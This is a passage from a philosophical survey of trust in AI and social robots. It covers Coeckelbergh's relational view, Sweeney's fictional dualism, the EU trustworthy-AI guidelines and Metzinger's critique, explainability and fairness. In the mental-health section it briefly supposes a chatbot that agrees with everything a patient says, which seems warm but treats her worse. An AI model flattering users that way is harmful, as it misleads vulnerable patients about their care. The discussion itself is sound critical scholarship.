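Evidence about the product can come from outside the relationship. EMJ's *Social Robot Therapy for Autism Treatment Shows Promise* reports on two randomised trials of robot-assisted therapy. In the first, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years attended twelve sessions in a clinic, and the results were equivalent to those of conventional therapy. A parent can use that result without feeling anything for the robot, but it gives her no reason to think that the recordings are safe.

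Sweeney's solution relies on users knowing that the character is a fiction. Some people with dementia, who are among PARO's main users, may be unable to keep this in mind, as may a four-year-old in therapy. For these users the fifth step may be true, and someone else has to judge the robot for them, as the therapist does under supervised autonomy.

Sweeney also describes her requirement in two ways. In some places she says that trust in a robot must rest on an independent judgement that the product is reliable, and in others that the owner only has to assume this implicitly. An unexamined assumption is very close to the basic confidence that Coeckelbergh describes. Sweeney still differs from him in holding that bad news about the product should end the owner's trust, however good the relationship has been.

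### Deception or performance?

In *Can we trust robots?*, Coeckelbergh holds that appearances support trust. Two of his other papers, *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012) and *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (2018), answer the charge that people are deceived by robots that appear trustworthy.

In the 2012 paper on emotional robots, Coeckelbergh separates three things the charge of deception might mean: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, or that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. A machine without intentions cannot intend to deceive, though the people who designed it might. The other two charges are harder to dismiss, but people also feign emotions, often out of politeness, and others usually still trust them.

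The 2018 paper replaces the language of deception with that of magic and performance. Coeckelbergh compares designers of talking machines to stage magicians, and says users help to create the illusion. He thinks the word "deception" assumes a sharp division between appearance and a reality behind it, and he rejects that division. On his account, designers and users share responsibility for the performance, and critics can still ask who has the power to shape it.

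The comparison with magic is a good reply to the complaint that robots lie to their owners. People who go to a magic show are not the magician's victims, and Sweeney agrees that most robot owners willingly play along. But the comparison does not answer her main point, because the audience at a magic show risks almost nothing, whereas Snowy's owner tells Snowy things that could harm the owner if they reached the wrong people. Coeckelbergh can blame the manufacturer for abusing its power if that happens. But to discover the abuse, somebody has to find out what the product does when it is not performing, and this brings back a difference between how the robot appears and what it does.

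Coeckelbergh could accommodate Sweeney's point by including hidden functions in his functional criterion, but this would work only if that criterion outweighs the social ones whenever the user has something serious to lose.

*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) raises a similar problem about moral status, which concerns who or what deserves moral consideration. Relational accounts derive moral status from how people interact and come to value one another, not from traits such as consciousness. Coeckelbergh has defended a relational account of moral consideration for robots since 2010. *Dangerous liaisons* is mainly about the moral status of human beings, and it objects that people often make mistakes in relating morally to others. Social AI makes such mistakes more likely because its makers design it to evoke moral responses. A relational account therefore needs further moral grounds for telling in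 which relations people ascribe moral status properly.

The paper's argument also applies to trust, though trust is not its subject. When a robot becomes part of someone's life over many months without anyone having planned it, the bond may reflect how well the robot has served her, but the bond is mostly evidence of good design if a company built the robot to create it as quickly as possible.

### Can a machine respond to trust?

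Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI at all. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, Pepijn Al (2023) argues from the purpose of trust. Drawing on Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, he argues that trust and trustworthiness help people overcome their vulnerabilities. Trust can do this only if the trusted party responds to being trusted. For example, a friend who knows that someone is counting on her has a further reason to turn up.

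He uses this to answer people who point out that we also trust animals and institutions. He argues that a dog or a hospital can respond to trust, but narrow AI, which performs only a limited range of tasks, cannot. He concludes that people should instead trust those who can respond to trust and be held responsible.

Abootaleb Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, defends trust in machines by rejecting three objections. The first is that trust requires reliability plus some further component, such as agency, which machines lack. The second is that people do not feel betrayed when a machine lets them down. The third is that trusting machines would be harmful.

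In Safdari's account, trust in a machine grows out of empathy rather than reliability. A person feels empathy with the machine and so perceives it as something like another mind. Safdari calls such a machine an "otheroid", which is close to Coeckelbergh's quasi-other. As the person and the machine interact over time, a basic form of trust can develop between them.

This would explain why Ruth, the care-home resident in the earlier example, could have a social relation with her robot but not with her kettle. But it would also make Coeckelbergh's social-relational criterion depend on appearances after all.

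Safdari's account does not answer Al's argument. Al can grant that people feel empathy with machines and even feel that they trust them. He would still say that this trust cannot serve its purpose, because the machine does not respond to it. People also feel empathy with characters in films, who can do nothing for them. A long history of good interactions is a better reason for confidence, but it is largely a record of reliability, and Safdari wanted trust to rest on more than reliability.

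### Trusting a chatbot with one's mental health

Al wrote about narrow AI, and his argument is harder to apply to chatbots that can converse on almost any subject. If a user tells a chatbot that she is counting on it, it may answer more carefully, and in that limited sense it responds to her trust. It is much less clear whether it also treats her dependence as a reason to help, as a good friend would, and she cannot tell from her conversations with it. The other part of his argument still applies, because if the advice is bad she can hold the company responsible but not the chatbot.

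The question has become practical in mental health. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that millions of people use general-purpose chatbots and wellness apps for unmet needs. It attributes this partly to growing loneliness, a shortage of providers and the cost of care for people with little or no insurance. Many of these users did not choose a chatbot over a therapist, which fits Coeckelbergh's view that people often already depend on something before they consider whether to trust it.

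Sweeney's 2026 paper starts from the assumption that a therapeutic relationship requires trust. Some philosophers argue that chatbots are not suitable objects of trust because they cannot take responsibility for what they do, act from good character or care about a patient's interests. Others agree with Coeckelbergh that people trust those who appear trustworthy and are "good players in the social game", without evaluating such qualities. On this view, chatbots can be good players.

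Sweeney brings fictional dualism to this dispute. Applied to a chatbot, it separates the character the patient talks to from the product the company runs. The patient could then confide in the character as long as the product did what the company advertised, such as keeping her conversations private.

However, appearing trustworthy and being trustworthy are harder to separate in a chatbot than in a robotic seal. How PARO handles data has nothing to do with how it moves when someone strokes it, but in talking therapy the conversation is the treatment. A chatbot that agrees with everything a patient says may seem warmer than one that challenges her, yet treat her worse, and she can judge its warmth and competence only by its words. Because chatbots now produce fluent, sympathetic speech so easily, she can infer very little from it about whether the treatment works.

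The patient therefore needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a clinical trial. Even that evidence can go out of date, because a company can replace the underlying model while keeping the chatbot's name and manner. Sweeney made the same point about Snowy, whose behaviour could stay the same while her software changed. The patient is unlikely to notice such a change or be able to test its effects, so somebody else would have to check for her.

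## Coeckelbergh and the European goal of trustworthy AI, 2018 to 2026

People who cannot check an AI system themselves depend on others to do it, and governments can decide who checks and what they look for. In 2018 the European Commission appointed Coeckelbergh and 51 others to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to advise it on such matters. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists four other members who work in philosophy, including Luciano Floridi, whose account of artificial agents Taddeo had built on, and Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz.

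### What the guidelines call trustworthy

The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* came out in April 2019. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and they set seven requirements for it:

1. human agency and oversight, so that people can step in
2. technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attack
3. privacy and sound governance of data
4. transparency about how the system works
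5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. the well-being of society and the environment
7. accountability for the system and its results

Before its mandate ended in July 2020, the group turned these requirements into a checklist that organisations can use to assess their own systems. The European Commission says the requirements also guided its plans for legislation, which led to the AI Act. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages, beginning with its bans on practices such as social scoring in February 2025.

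Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, reports that the philosopher Mark Ryan found three possible objects of trust in the group's work: the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the whole system of people and machines. Critics have mostly attacked the idea of trusting the technology.

### Metzinger's objection

Metzinger criticised the guidelines in the week they appeared, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also objected that good, robust AI can help an unethical company or government behave unethically more effectively. He thought the talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets. Yet he considered the guidelines the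 best in the world on the subject, and said that the United States and China had nothing comparable.

If Metzinger is right about the concept, machines cannot be untrustworthy either. Taken literally, the title of Pritchard's *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026) would then be as mistaken as the Commission's slogan. But people who call a chatbot untrustworthy often mean only that nobody should rely on it, and a defender of the guidelines could use "trustworthy" in the same loose way. Freiman warns that this usage may lead people to hold machines responsible and stop holding anyone else responsible.

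The practical objection applies to robustness but not to all seven requirements. A system that a government uses to track its critics may be very robust and still fail the privacy requirement. However, a developer who fills in the checklist cannot know what every later customer will do with the product.

### The article of April 2020

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper with its plans for regulating AI. Two months later Metzinger and Coeckelbergh assessed it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article for the German briefing service Tagesspiegel Background. They called the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable", but saw "fundamental conceptual problems" in applying the word "trustworthy" to a technology rather than to the people who use it. They argued that users such as the governments of Hungary and Poland, or Facebook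 and Google, might use robust, reliable and largely transparent systems for purposes that the White Paper opposed.

They thought the strongest proposal was to assess AI systems before they go on sale to European consumers, because this encourages developers to build ethics in from the start. But they objected to the White Paper's proposal to limit these assessments to high-risk sectors. Applications move between sectors and risks change over time, so a product not flagged as high-risk could enter the market and later cause harm in an unexpected area.

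They also listed what the White Paper left out. The expert group had proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, and the Commission ignored the idea. The White Paper did not mention autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament had voted 566 to 47 in 2018 for a resolution calling for negotiations on a ban.

Their last complaint was that the Commission published the White Paper without waiting for the group's final results, leaving the members to read about it in the press. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Freiman takes this as a charge of ethics-washing, which means adopting the language of ethics to fend off criticism and regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. He thinks the charge is more serious because two members made it. It does not depend on the conceptual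 objection, since the Commission could also have used a clear slogan for ethics-washing, and ethicists with real influence could still have chosen a confused one.

### Does the article fit the 2012 paper?

In 2012 Coeckelbergh called it one-sided to trace all trust in machines back to the people behind them. In 2020 he put his name to a sentence that seems to trace trustworthiness back to people in much the same way. There are at least three ways to read this.

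The objection in the article is to ascribing trustworthiness to technology rather than to human beings, not to treating it as a property. This makes it difficult to read the two texts as being about different things. That reading relies on a distinction between trust and trustworthiness. The 2012 paper describes trust, which is a relation between a person and whatever she trusts, and nothing in it implies that any robot is trustworthy. The term "trustworthy AI" ascribes a property to a product, and a company can use it before anyone has used the product.

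Another reading is that Coeckelbergh changed his mind, but the evidence for this is weak. In a 2019 paper he assumes that only humans can be responsible for what AI does. But he says he makes this assumption to prepare for other arguments, and he repeats his older claim that advanced AI can appear to be a responsible agent. He had also already accepted in 2012 that robots lack freedom.

The article may also be a compromise between its authors, and its wording supports this. In 2019 Metzinger had written that ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy", and the joint article uses almost the same phrase. However, it replaces his "conceptual nonsense" with "fundamental conceptual problems" and then immediately praises the ideal. It also states that "Facebook AI is not Trustworthy AI", which makes little sense if the term is nonsense. Compromise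 seems the most likely explanation, and it is compatible with the first reading, because Coeckelbergh could have accepted Metzinger's sentence while understanding it in his own way.

### Who owes an explanation to whom

Coeckelbergh's own contribution to the debate is clearer in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019, in print 2020), which is about responsibility, not trust. The paper starts from two conditions that go back to Aristotle. A person is responsible for an action if she has enough control over it and knows what she is doing.

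AI makes both conditions harder to meet. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the candidates for responsibility included the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state that regulated the tests. Knowledge is a problem because even the developers of a machine-learning system may be unable to say how it reached a particular decision.

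The usual argument for explainable AI is that people must understand a system to use it responsibly. Coeckelbergh adds a second argument, that we are also responsible to the people our actions affect, who may ask us for reasons. Suppose a judge lengthens a prison sentence because software predicts that the defendant will offend again, and she cannot explain the prediction. She fails on both counts, because she does not really know what she is doing and has no answer for the defendant. In an interview with Christian Höller, *The Price of Freedom* (2021), Coeckelbergh said that a judge in this position has a duty to be able to explain her decision.

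On this view, the machine only has to be transparent enough for one person to give reasons to another; it does not have to explain itself. People usually tell each other what the listener wants and needs to know, rather than giving a complete causal explanation. Coeckelbergh therefore thinks we should probably not ask more of people who use AI than we ask of anyone else. He suggests asking the people a system affects what kind of explanation they need, and giving them a legal right to it. Some systems, such as those used in high-frequency trading and missile defence, act too fast for anyone to give reasons in time. He asks whether society should allow that degree of automation.

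*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) starts from this relational idea of responsibility but argues that devices which cannot answer us cut off some of the connections in our lives, so it is worth satisfying our demands for answers from some of these devices. Coeckelbergh's reasons for leaving explanation to humans count against this, because a device can produce a sentence that sounds like a reason but, on his assumptions, cannot take responsibility for it.

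The duty to explain fits the phenomenological-social approach better than the contractarian one, because the defendant has made no agreement with the judge. It also fills a gap in the 2012 paper, which did not say which expectations within a relation matter morally. Here, people can expect reasons because a decision affects them. But this covers a great many people, and Coeckelbergh does not say where the duty stops. He includes people who are only remotely affected, such as those who pay more for food because of automated trading, and it seems too much to say that each of them can demand an explanation from the programmer.

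An explanation can also reduce trust. A man who learns that a bank refused him a loan because of his neighbourhood has good reason to trust the bank less. Coeckelbergh's argument allows for this, because the bank owes him the reason whether or not it makes him trust the bank. Such a case is harder to reconcile with a policy that aims to make people trust AI.

### A property or a relation?

In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, which does not cite Coeckelbergh, Durán and Pozzi (2025) treat trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as the trusted party's goodwill or commitment, and trustworthiness as a property of that party. Whether AI could ever supply the extra factor is disputed, and Durán and Pozzi think researchers should first find out how to establish that a system is reliable.

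Computational reliabilism, as they call it, is one way to establish reliability without opening the black box. Researchers look at technical tests, the scientific practice behind the system and how well its results hold up in expert debate. For example, the AI company BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Without needing to know how the software had found the drug, other researchers warned that it might cause infections in certain patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for them.

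This may be enough for a scientist, but Coeckelbergh's defendant wants to know why the judge decided as she did in his case, and telling him that the software is usually right does not answer that. Durán and Pozzi recognise a similar problem. If a generally reliable system classifies one cancer patient as healthy, it still counts as reliable on this account, and it is unclear whether doctors may keep relying on it. Explaining how the software works might not help the defendant much either. Durán and Pozzi point out that we can show how an algorithm sorts photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" and still have no reason to believe the result.

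Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, agree with Durán and Pozzi that trust takes more than reliability, but they see trustworthiness as a relation that people experience, not a property that a system can have. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others, and propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity" (openly justifying how and why a system was designed). They cite Coeckelbergh's book *AI Ethics* (2020), not his 2012 paper, for the point that calling artefacts trustworthy can hide the responsibility of the people behind them. He and Metzinger made a similar point, also in 2020.

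Amugongo and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a system that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, doctors, pharmacists and developers would decide together what the system is for, which data it uses and what counts as success, which might be fewer unnecessary prescriptions without delays in treatment. Once the system was in use, a dashboard would show how often it fails, and the developers could return to an earlier version if an update made it worse. If its advice harmed a patient, the team would have to admit the failure and work to repair the damage. Amugongo and colleagues concede that they cannot yet measure the trust this would produce. Patients who attend the workshops may come to trust the developers, but most patients will encounter the system later, know nothing about the workshops and may not share that trust.

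Durán and Pozzi give an example that is a problem for anyone who reduces trustworthiness to a relation. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients very likely trusted her, and some may have felt that the relationship was a good one. She was still untrustworthy, but showing this took facts from outside the relationship. Sweeney raises the same problem about social robots. Amugongo and colleagues can partly answer it, since integrity and published failure rates would help to expose a fraud. But those safeguards work by revealing facts about the doctor or the system that are true regardless of what the patients feel.

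### Beyond the user and the machine

Durán and Pozzi consider only individuals who deal with AI systems, and leave trust at the level of groups and institutions to later research. Other recent proposals start at that level. McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, argue that trust emerges from interactions in a large network of social actors, which includes politicians, the media, universities and public bodies as well as AI companies. They therefore think that regulating the industry is not enough, and that policymakers who want trustworthy AI must first combat "post-truth" politics and restore trust in democratic institutions.

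Coeckelbergh (2025) describes an influence in the opposite direction. He argues that misinformation, epistemic bubbles and other risks of language models threaten the knowledge on which democracy depends. If both papers are right, distrust in public life lowers trust in AI, and AI in turn makes public life harder to trust. That makes it difficult to repair one before the other, as McIntyre and colleagues want to. Restoring trust in democratic institutions could take decades, and meanwhile people need to know whether a particular chatbot gives sound medical advice.

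Conover and Russo also worked on an analysis of the AI Act that reaches a more modest conclusion. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) hold that trust in the full sense exists only between people, and that it extends to a machine by analogy, because someone who trusts the machine trusts the people and processes that produced it. They want new regulation to address reliability problems, not to increase trust in AI, and they want lawyers to examine whether existing liability law can handle harm done by AI. They do not cite Coeckelbergh, and their view is closer to Pitt's, since they trace trust in machines back to people. But they spread that trust across many people and institutions. Durán and Pozzi point out that designers cannot always foresee what a system that keeps learning will do, which is a difficulty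 for anyone who places all the trust in designers. Spreading the trust helps with this difficulty, but it also brings back the problem of shared responsibility from the Arizona accident, because everyone in a large network can blame someone else.

In *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, a talk at the Oxford Internet Institute, Stamboliev (2026) asks whose interests an AI system takes into account. She starts from the political scientist Russell Hardin rather than from Coeckelbergh. Hardin holds that I can trust you if your own interests include mine. In her view, AI is trustworthy only if it demonstrably includes the interests of those it affects, especially vulnerable groups.

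In an invented example, a bank's software assesses 1,000 creditworthy applicants, 100 of whom belong to a minority. It wrongly rejects 20 of the minority applicants (20 per cent) and 18 of the 900 others (2 per cent). Its overall error rate is 3.8 per cent, so it would pass a test that required 95 per cent accuracy. Stamboliev would not call it trustworthy, because it wrongly rejects minority applicants at ten times the rate of the others. An assessor could reach the same verdict under the European guidelines, which require non-discrimination. But Stamboliev makes the interests of vulnerable groups a condition of trustworthiness, so the bank could not offset the 20 wrongly rejected applicants with a good score on robustness or transparency.
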